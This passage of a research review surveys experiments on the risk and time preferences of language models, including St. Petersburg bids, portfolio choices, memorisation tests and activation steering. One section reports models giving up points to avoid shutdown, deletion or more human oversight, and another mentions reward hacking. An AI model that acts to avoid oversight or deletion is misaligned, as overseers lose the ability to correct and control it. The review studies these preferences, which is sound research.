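The judges coded only the visible replies, and a reasoning model can consider the scenario in hidden reasoning without mentioning it in a short answer. Some of the rise from 35% to 93% in GPT's replies could therefore reflect a change in what the model reports, though the smaller effect of stories on its choices suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

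### A game with infinite expected value

The St. Petersburg game tests whether a model will follow expected value when the result is absurd. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of reaching each prize halves as the prize doubles, so every possible toss adds $1 to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

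Someone who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play the St. Petersburg game, but people typically offer only a small sum. Daniel Bernoulli explained this by arguing that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. With logarithmic utility, someone with $100 would pay at most about $8 to play, and someone with $10,000 about $14.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models, ranging from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, for the most they would pay to play the game. They excluded models that couldn't work out the game's expected value, so poor arithmetic can't easily explain a low bid. They asked for only a number and switched off reasoning for most models, though OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 used a medium amount of reasoning.

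Each model answered each question 10 times at temperature 0, where its answers vary least, and 30 times at 0.7, where they vary more. Each model's bid is the median of its answers at that temperature. At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 models gave a finite bid, and the median across models was $20. At 0.7, 26 did, and the median was $10. These bids look like the cautious bids people make.

To find out what lay behind them, Huang and colleagues changed the game in four ways:

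- They stopped it after 20 tosses, which reduces the expected value to $21.
- They gave the model $10,000 and 100 games at the same price, so it could pay at most $100 a game.
- They told the model that it had either $100 or $10,000.
- They gave it a low-, middle- or high-paid job: sorting farm produce, nursing or managing computer systems.

The table shows how many of the 28 models gave what the researchers call a "computationally rational" response. For the first three changes, this mostly means bidding $21, bidding the full $100 a game, or offering all or nearly all of the stated wealth. For jobs, it means an infinite or similarly extreme bid. The last two columns come from prompts that asked for the game's expected value before the bid.

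| Change to the game | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Expected value first, 0 | Expected value first, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 20 tosses | 25 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 games with $10,000 | 15 | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| Wealth of $100 or $10,000 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| Low-, middle- or high-paid job | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The most revealing result comes from the game shortened to 20 tosses, which never pays more than the original and occasionally pays less, because a run of 20 tails ends it with a prize of about $1 million. Nobody should pay more for it than for the original, whatever their attitude to risk. Yet at temperature 0.7, half the models bid $10 or less for the original, while 26 of the 28 bid $21 or something equally extreme for the shortened version. At least eleven models must therefore have bid more for the shortened version.

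Doubt that anyone could pay an enormous prize could justify a low bid for the original game. If the bank has about $1 million, the original game is also worth about $21, so a bid of $20 is reasonable. But a bid of $10 would imply that the bank has only about $500. It would still be inconsistent to assume such a small bank in the original game but one that can pay $1 million in the shortened game.

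Following expected value in the repeated game is also reckless. A player who paid $100 a game for 100 games would lose money more than 98% of the time, because the high average depends on very rare prizes. Even so, around half the models bid the maximum.

The models' caution doesn't seem to come from a stable concern about losing money. When told how much wealth they had, thirteen models bid all or nearly all of it, or an infinite amount, though at most three had bid an infinite amount in the original game. Only five raised their bids moderately when they had more money, which is what Bernoulli's explanation predicts. When the prompt gave them a job, only four models at temperature 0 and six at 0.7 raised their bids steadily with the job's pay.

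A low bid in the original game is therefore a poor guide to how careful a model will be elsewhere. Models may recall what people typically pay in this famous puzzle, then calculate when a change to the game gives a finite answer. They may also generally offer modest sums when a calculation gives no usable price. Huang and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

Asking models for the expected value first didn't remove the apparent caution. Twenty-three of the 28 models still gave a finite bid for the original game, with a median of $10 at temperature 0 and $20 at 0.7. But in the repeated game and the versions with stated wealth, the request made more models bid as much as they could. Calculating the expected value therefore strongly influences bids when it points to a bid the model can make, but most models' bids don't follow it when it is infinite.

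### Human cues and instruction tuning

Huang and colleagues also told the models to imagine being human. Across 28 models and four changes to the game, this increased the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112 at temperature 0, but only from 17 to 22 at temperature 0.7. Most patterns didn't change, so even this instruction rarely made a model respond to wealth, repetition and limits as people are thought to.

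In three pairs of Qwen3 models at temperature 0, the instruct version bid less than the base version in 25 of 48 comparisons and more in five. Computationally rational patterns fell from 17 of 42 in the base models to 8 in the instruct models, but human-like patterns rose only from 2 to 5. At temperature 0.7, human-like patterns fell from 3 to 1. Instruction tuning seems to lower bids more often than it makes bidding patterns human-like.

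One of the three pairs may compare two tuned models instead of a base model and a tuned one. The paper lists the 8- and 14-billion-parameter base models with "Base" in their names, but it lists the third base model as Qwen3-30B-A3B, without "Base". If the same naming applies, that model has had further training.

The "human-like" label also has limits, because Huang and colleagues based it on earlier research and did not give people the same prompts. Some people would probably offer the same amount whether they were nurses or managers. The 20-toss result doesn't depend on this label, because paying more for a game that is never better makes no sense for people or models.

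### Do models imitate people?

For choices with no agreed answer, some models' explanations describe their answers as imitating people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, DeepSeek's explanation described its choices between dated payments as a simulation of a likely human response, and Qwen3's was similar. Others calculated the percentage return on waiting, and Grok's explanation referred to a discount rate.

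The details of DeepSeek's explanation are inconsistent. The model switched to a later payment of 20 cents when the earlier one fell to 14 cents, and it described the gain as about 30% when it is 43%. In another answer it switched at 16 cents and described both choices as plausible for a person.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (*Mimicry Without Understanding*, 2026) tested imitation directly by telling GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B how people had behaved in a made-up experiment. The models then accepted or rejected coin flips that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. The researchers estimated how heavily each model weighed losses relative to gains, where a weight of 1 means losses and gains count equally.

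For Qwen, the weight was 1.74 after a report that people disliked losses and about 0.93 after a report that they sought gains. For GPT-4o, the weights were about 1.24 and 1.07. Whether the report described 43 people or 10,583 made almost no difference. A model that treated the report as evidence about the best choice should have responded more strongly to the larger sample.

The paper also reports that GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading research that described strong loss aversion as a bias. Its estimated weight on losses was 1.09 when it read nothing and 1.79 after it read an abstract reporting an average of 1.96 in people. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the model may have been following that instruction.

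Calculation limited how much GPT-4o imitated people. When it considered all the coin flips together, the reported human behaviour affected its answers only when the possible gain and loss were equal. Accepting and rejecting then have the same expected value, so imitating people doesn't lower it. This suggests that newer models might imitate people less on gambles because they act on expected value more, while still imitating them when the options have equal expected value.

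### Altered problems and tests of memorisation

One direct way to test whether a model is remembering a particular experiment, rather than imitating people, is to change the setting of a famous problem but keep its structure. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) turned the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley, into a plane crash. Only two of the models tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, answered consistently across the versions. The changed answers don't prove memorisation, because the new setting may have raised different moral considerations.

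Other answers change little when the question is reworded. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) repeated a well-known question about a shop raising the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated it into ten languages and wrote new versions about goods such as bread and sunscreen. GPT-4's fairness judgments followed broadly the same pattern across these versions, so it wasn't relying only on the original wording.

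Unlike those two studies, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) concerns gambles. It uses new scenarios with three options instead of the usual two, so that models could not have seen the problems in training. The models' choices still showed patterns described by prospect theory and depended on the scenario. The author suggests that models pick up these tendencies from ordinary language, without having to remember any particular experiment.

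Researchers can also look for signs of memorised text in the probabilities a model assigns to each word. *LogProber* (2024) adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and fits a curve to the running total:

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

Here x is the position in the text. The total keeps falling for ordinary text because each new word is somewhat unexpected. If the model has memorised the text, it soon predicts almost every word and the total levels off early. A high B is therefore a warning sign of memorisation.

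*Centaur* (2024) applied this test to every experiment in Psych-101, a large collection of psychology studies that includes choices between gambles, and found no evidence of memorisation. This is the closest thing to a direct test on choice problems, but it only checks whether a model has memorised the prompts' wording. A model could pass and still recall from a textbook which answer economists consider rational.

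Such tests can also suggest memorisation where there is none. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to pick out published descriptions of places from altered versions. The model chose the original 47.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But it did exactly as well on unpublished descriptions, so it must have been responding to something in the style of the text.

None of these studies used a memorisation test with an unpublished control on the gambles where newer models move toward expected value. Such a test would be of limited use for the token game anyway, because a model can get the answer by halving 20. Researchers could better separate memory from calculation by changing the odds and payoffs at random and adding options that make the familiar answer wrong.

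## Do the choices behave as stable preferences would?

If a model has a stable attitude to risk, its choices should stay the same when someone rewords the question or adds an option that nobody would want. Its caution may grow with the stakes, but only in a way that a single utility function could produce. Its caution should also depend on whether the payoff is money, computing power or worthless game tokens, because these differ in value. A model repeating a remembered answer may choose differently when the wording or the options change. If it instead applied a rule such as maximising expected value, its choices would survive those changes but would also stay the same whatever the kind of payoff.

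No model has clearly passed all of these tests. GPT-5.6's choices are among the most stable, but they depend little on what the payoff is for. Claude Opus 5's choices do depend on the payoff's purpose, but they also change with details that shouldn't matter.

### The scores behind a choice

Before a language model writes a word, it gives every word it could write a score, called a logit. Buchanan and Foster used these scores to study the portfolio choices in which all twelve of their models were risk averse. Each model had to answer with a single token, "A" or "B". At the setting they used, the gap between the two scores gives the odds of choosing A over B:

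u(A) − u(B) = ln[P(A) / P(B)]

Economists often assume that people's choices follow the same formula, with utilities in place of scores, but they have to infer the utilities from choices. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly for seven open models. For the five proprietary models, they estimated the gaps from repeated answers. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the value

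V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a positive β means risk aversion. They asked each question in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position, then found the β that best explained the choices.

The estimates ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. They imply that Qwen3 8B would value a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% the same as a guaranteed return of about 7.1%, while Ministral would accept a guaranteed loss of about 1.3% to avoid that portfolio. These figures are extrapolations because the experiment offered no guaranteed returns.

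The choices were consistent in several ways. After correction for position, every model always favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. Preference cycles were uncommon, and other work had found that they become rarer in more capable models. When a model's first two choices implied a ranking of three portfolios, its third choice matched that ranking at least 95% of the time, except in Claude Haiku 4.5, which matched it 86% of the time. Using a new random selection of portfolios changed the β estimates for the open models by no more than about 12%, although the formula fitted those choices less well.

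### Three wordings of one question

The estimates held up much less well when Buchanan and Foster changed the wording. They gave the open models the same portfolios in a compact list and in differently phrased sentences, with these estimates of β:

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Rephrased sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
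| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 were fairly steady, but Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most risk averse of the seven models to almost risk neutral. Its estimates imply that the portfolio with a 10% expected return is equivalent to a guaranteed return of 0.9% under the original wording and 9.9% in the compact list. The larger Llama model was steadier than the smaller one, but the reverse was true for Qwen, so size doesn't explain which models were steady.

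Some frontier models are far more stable on the token game. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded it in 37 ways, for instance by changing "50% chance" to "5 in 10 times". They also tried adding 31 different sentences that shouldn't matter, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer. After they excluded the fifth of the results that varied most, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 did not change, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's changed by at most 0.004 tokens. Opus 5's varied by about 0.9 tokens in both tests. These models were not given the portfolio questions, so they may be less stable there.

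### An option that nobody should choose

If a third portfolio has a lower return and a higher risk than two others, adding it shouldn't affect the choice between those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster tested a strict version, in which the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other must stay the same. Their index equals 1 when those odds don't change.

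Every model fell short, with scores from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4. If the effect were the same in every question, a score of 0.12 would mean the useless option changed the odds by a factor of about 15.

A low index may reflect decisiveness as well as confusion. A model that prefers one portfolio at odds of 1,000 to 1 will choose it just as reliably at 15,000 to 1. Among the seven open models, the index fell almost steadily as the scores responded more strongly to differences in value. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly decisive scores, and the index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. They conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not.

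The order of the options was a bigger practical problem. In the open models, it never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of the choices that traded a higher return against a higher risk, and 42% of the choices between portfolios that the model valued roughly equally. The 14% is more worrying than the 42%, because a person with no strong preference might also pick the first option.

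### From $10 to $10 million

A preference can change with the stakes without being unstable. Mikaelson and colleagues tested six models on even-odds gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, so the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. The table shows how much of the expected value each model gave up for certainty:

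| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |
| Qwen3 8B | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the frontier models may become more cautious as stakes rise because they learned this from data on people, who do the same, or because later training taught it to them. They point out that a test with small sums won't predict how such a model handles large ones.

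However, one utility function can produce this pattern. Someone who already has $100,000 and a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.6 would be almost exactly neutral about the $10 gamble, which barely affects their wealth, but would give up about 8% of the expected value of the $10 million gamble to avoid the risk. GPT-5.6's results at both ends of the scale fit this description, so its exact neutrality over tokens and its caution over millions could come from the same preference, although the prompt did not specify any existing wealth.

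Sonnet 5 is harder to fit. A coefficient of 2 and savings of only $15 would give roughly the right figures at $10 and $10 million. But nearly all of the increase would then happen by $1,000, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues describe a progressive rise.

The other two models only had to compare two numbers to appear risk-neutral, because the prompt stated each gamble's expected value. In the same researchers' tests of bare gambles, Llama 4 Maverick was cautious, and became more so as the stakes and the spread of the payoffs increased. Its apparent attitude to risk seems to depend on how the researchers present the gambles.

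### Who receives the payoff, and what it buys

Mikaelson and colleagues also had nine models play the token game for themselves, for a person and for another AI. When choosing for someone else, the model had to estimate what that person or system would prefer. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B made no meaningful distinction. The certainty equivalents for the other five were:

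| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a person, which makes sense if they expect people to be risk averse. Mikaelson and colleagues take the other four models' indifference as a sign of strong commitment to expected value. But a person might reasonably be neutral about a few tokens with no stated use.

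The game is a better test when the tokens have a use. In further versions, a person's tokens were worth $10 each, while an AI's tokens determined either how many extra processor cores it would get or how strongly its future answers would be steered toward helpful behaviour. Of 42 usable comparisons with the original game, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them toward caution. Sonnet 5, which had treated everyone alike, became slightly more cautious when a person's money was at stake. GPT-5.6's choices did not change with any of the consequences.

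Reading these results as attitudes to risk assumes that more is better, as in the autonomy vignette, so they don't show that a model wants processor cores. The shift toward caution could also reflect a general habit of answering more carefully when a prompt mentions real consequences.

### Rules, judgment and noise

Perfectly stable choices are weak evidence of a preference because a fixed rule would also produce them. A calculator programmed to compare averages would make the same choice in every rewording of the token game. It would also switch from the gamble to the sure amount at a single point, as most of the newer models do. People usually switch gradually, choosing the sure amount more often as it rises.

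A model that changes its answer with the context may be using good judgment. In one reply about the pension fund, Opus 5 noted that the fund owes its members largely fixed pensions. A bad decade could force cuts to those pensions, and a surplus would help members less than the cuts would hurt them. This is a sound reason to accept a lower expected return, though the numbers in the prompt don't capture it. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became cautious in this scenario, so even they don't always choose by expected return alone.

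But Opus 5's valuation of the token gamble also depended on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately, even though this doesn't change the decision. To distinguish judgment from noise, researchers could change one relevant fact, such as by saying that the fund already has enough money to pay every pension. A model exercising judgment should then become less cautious, while rewording that leaves the relevant facts unchanged should not have that effect.

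Some apparent instability also comes from the tests themselves. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' stories, such as one about agricultural policy, most of the variation came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the payoff. A model with stable preferences could still change its choices to follow that instruction.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Mikaelson and colleagues cite research in which people's attitudes to risk differ between areas of life such as money and health, and between hypothetical and real payments. If we still accept that people have preferences, similar variation in a model's choices doesn't show that it has none.

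### Giving up points to avoid a penalty

Researchers can also look for preferences by testing whether a model will give something up. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. In five versions of the test, choosing 3 also brought a penalty with a severity from 0 to 10: less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brought free time.

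They classified only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario as meaningfully coherent, and 26 as showing no trade-off. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest evidence of coherence, since the severity or reward significantly affected their choices in all six scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 rarely gave up points except to avoid deletion.

The count of five probably understates how orderly the choices were. Choices qualified as coherent only if the model's rate of choosing an option moved in one direction across all eleven levels of severity. With 50 answers at each level, a small chance reversal could disqualify them. In at least eight of the 17 combinations classified as "weak", the rate at which the model chose its main option changed by more than 80 percentage points.

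The 26 cases without a trade-off don't show that the models lack preferences either. The prompt gave the models the goal of maximising points, so a model that always chose 3 was following instructions. A model might also not have believed that a number game could lead to its deletion.

There was no steady trend between generations. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded in none of the six scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them, but GPT-4o responded in all six and GPT-5 in only three. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck also told the models that it was the final round, to test whether the models avoided penalties only to earn more points later. The results did not fit that explanation well, although this version had only ten answers at each level.

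### From stated preferences to behaviour

A preference should also affect what a model does when nobody is asking about it. Fish and colleagues' finding that lottery choices didn't predict a model's advice suggests that it may not. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also suggests this. The study ranked outcomes by each model's choices, then had the model write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking.

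Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt pleaded for a strong effort. The models also did worse work when success would fund something harmful. The judges preferred that work in only 40.5% of comparisons with work done under a prompt that named no sponsor.

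This shows that the rankings don't work as incentives for quality, but they may still be meaningful. A conscientious translator might do equally good work whichever charity benefits. The paper also describes a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore affect decisions directly about the outcome without affecting effort.

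*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's answers to direct questions to estimate how much the model values its own payoff, a partner's payoff, equality and the environment. It then uses these estimates to predict the model's choices in the final round of several games. Nothing comes after that round, so differences in planning or patience can't explain a wrong prediction. Predictions of the model's own monetary payoff were the most consistently wrong, which is a problem for using choices about money to forecast behaviour.

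None of these experiments connects lottery answers to risky actions by an AI agent. Mikaelson and colleagues leave that to future research, including whether their risk profiles can predict reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

### Risk and time inside the model

Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, looked for preferences in a model's internal activity. Using prompts that produce cautious or bold answers, they found a "risk axis", a direction in this activity that reliably orders the model's lottery choices. Pushing the activity toward risk seeking lowered the implied discount rate, making the model more patient, and pushing it toward risk aversion raised the rate. Both had only a weak effect on how generously the model shared money. Leng and Nguyen report that people who are more risk averse tend instead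 to be more patient.

This suggests that risk and time preferences are connected inside the models, but the connection may partly come from how discount rates are calculated. Steering a model toward risk aversion may raise the later payment at which it chooses to wait only because each extra dollar adds less utility. A researcher who assumes risk neutrality would mistake that for impatience.

A direction that affects risky choices also may not represent the model's own attitude to risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* compares several ways of finding such a direction in Gemma 2 9B. Two use the model's responses to gambles. A third compares the model's internal activity on words related to risk with its activity on words related to safety, so it is based on the concept of risk rather than on the model's choices.

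Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced the parts of Qwen3-4B that affect its time-preference choices. One of their methods, activation patching, copies a component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see whether the choice changes. Several methods pointed to the middle and later layers, especially one component in layer 24. A simple probe of activity in layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term content with 99.2% accuracy.

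The researchers then added a vector representing a long-term outlook to the model's activations. At layer 22, this multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. The effect was much weaker at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate, so information that is easy to read from a layer doesn't necessarily drive the choice there. The same region also contains information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, so it isn't devoted solely to time preference.

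Without a deadline in the prompt, Qwen3-4B's preference between earlier and later payments stayed the same when the options swapped places, which is evidence of a real, if limited, preference. But when a deadline ruled out the later payment, the model still chose it about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. A probe could read time information from the model's internal representations, but the model didn't reliably use that information to choose an option that could meet the deadline.

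Steering experiments show that changing a representation can change a model's choices, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, but they don't show that the model wants anything. Any model that can play a cautious investor on request must represent caution in some form, and strengthening that representation should make its answers more cautious even if it has no attitude to risk of its own. Evidence that a model wants something would require the same representation to guide its actions across different tasks when nobody has given it a role, including when those actions make its assigned task harder.
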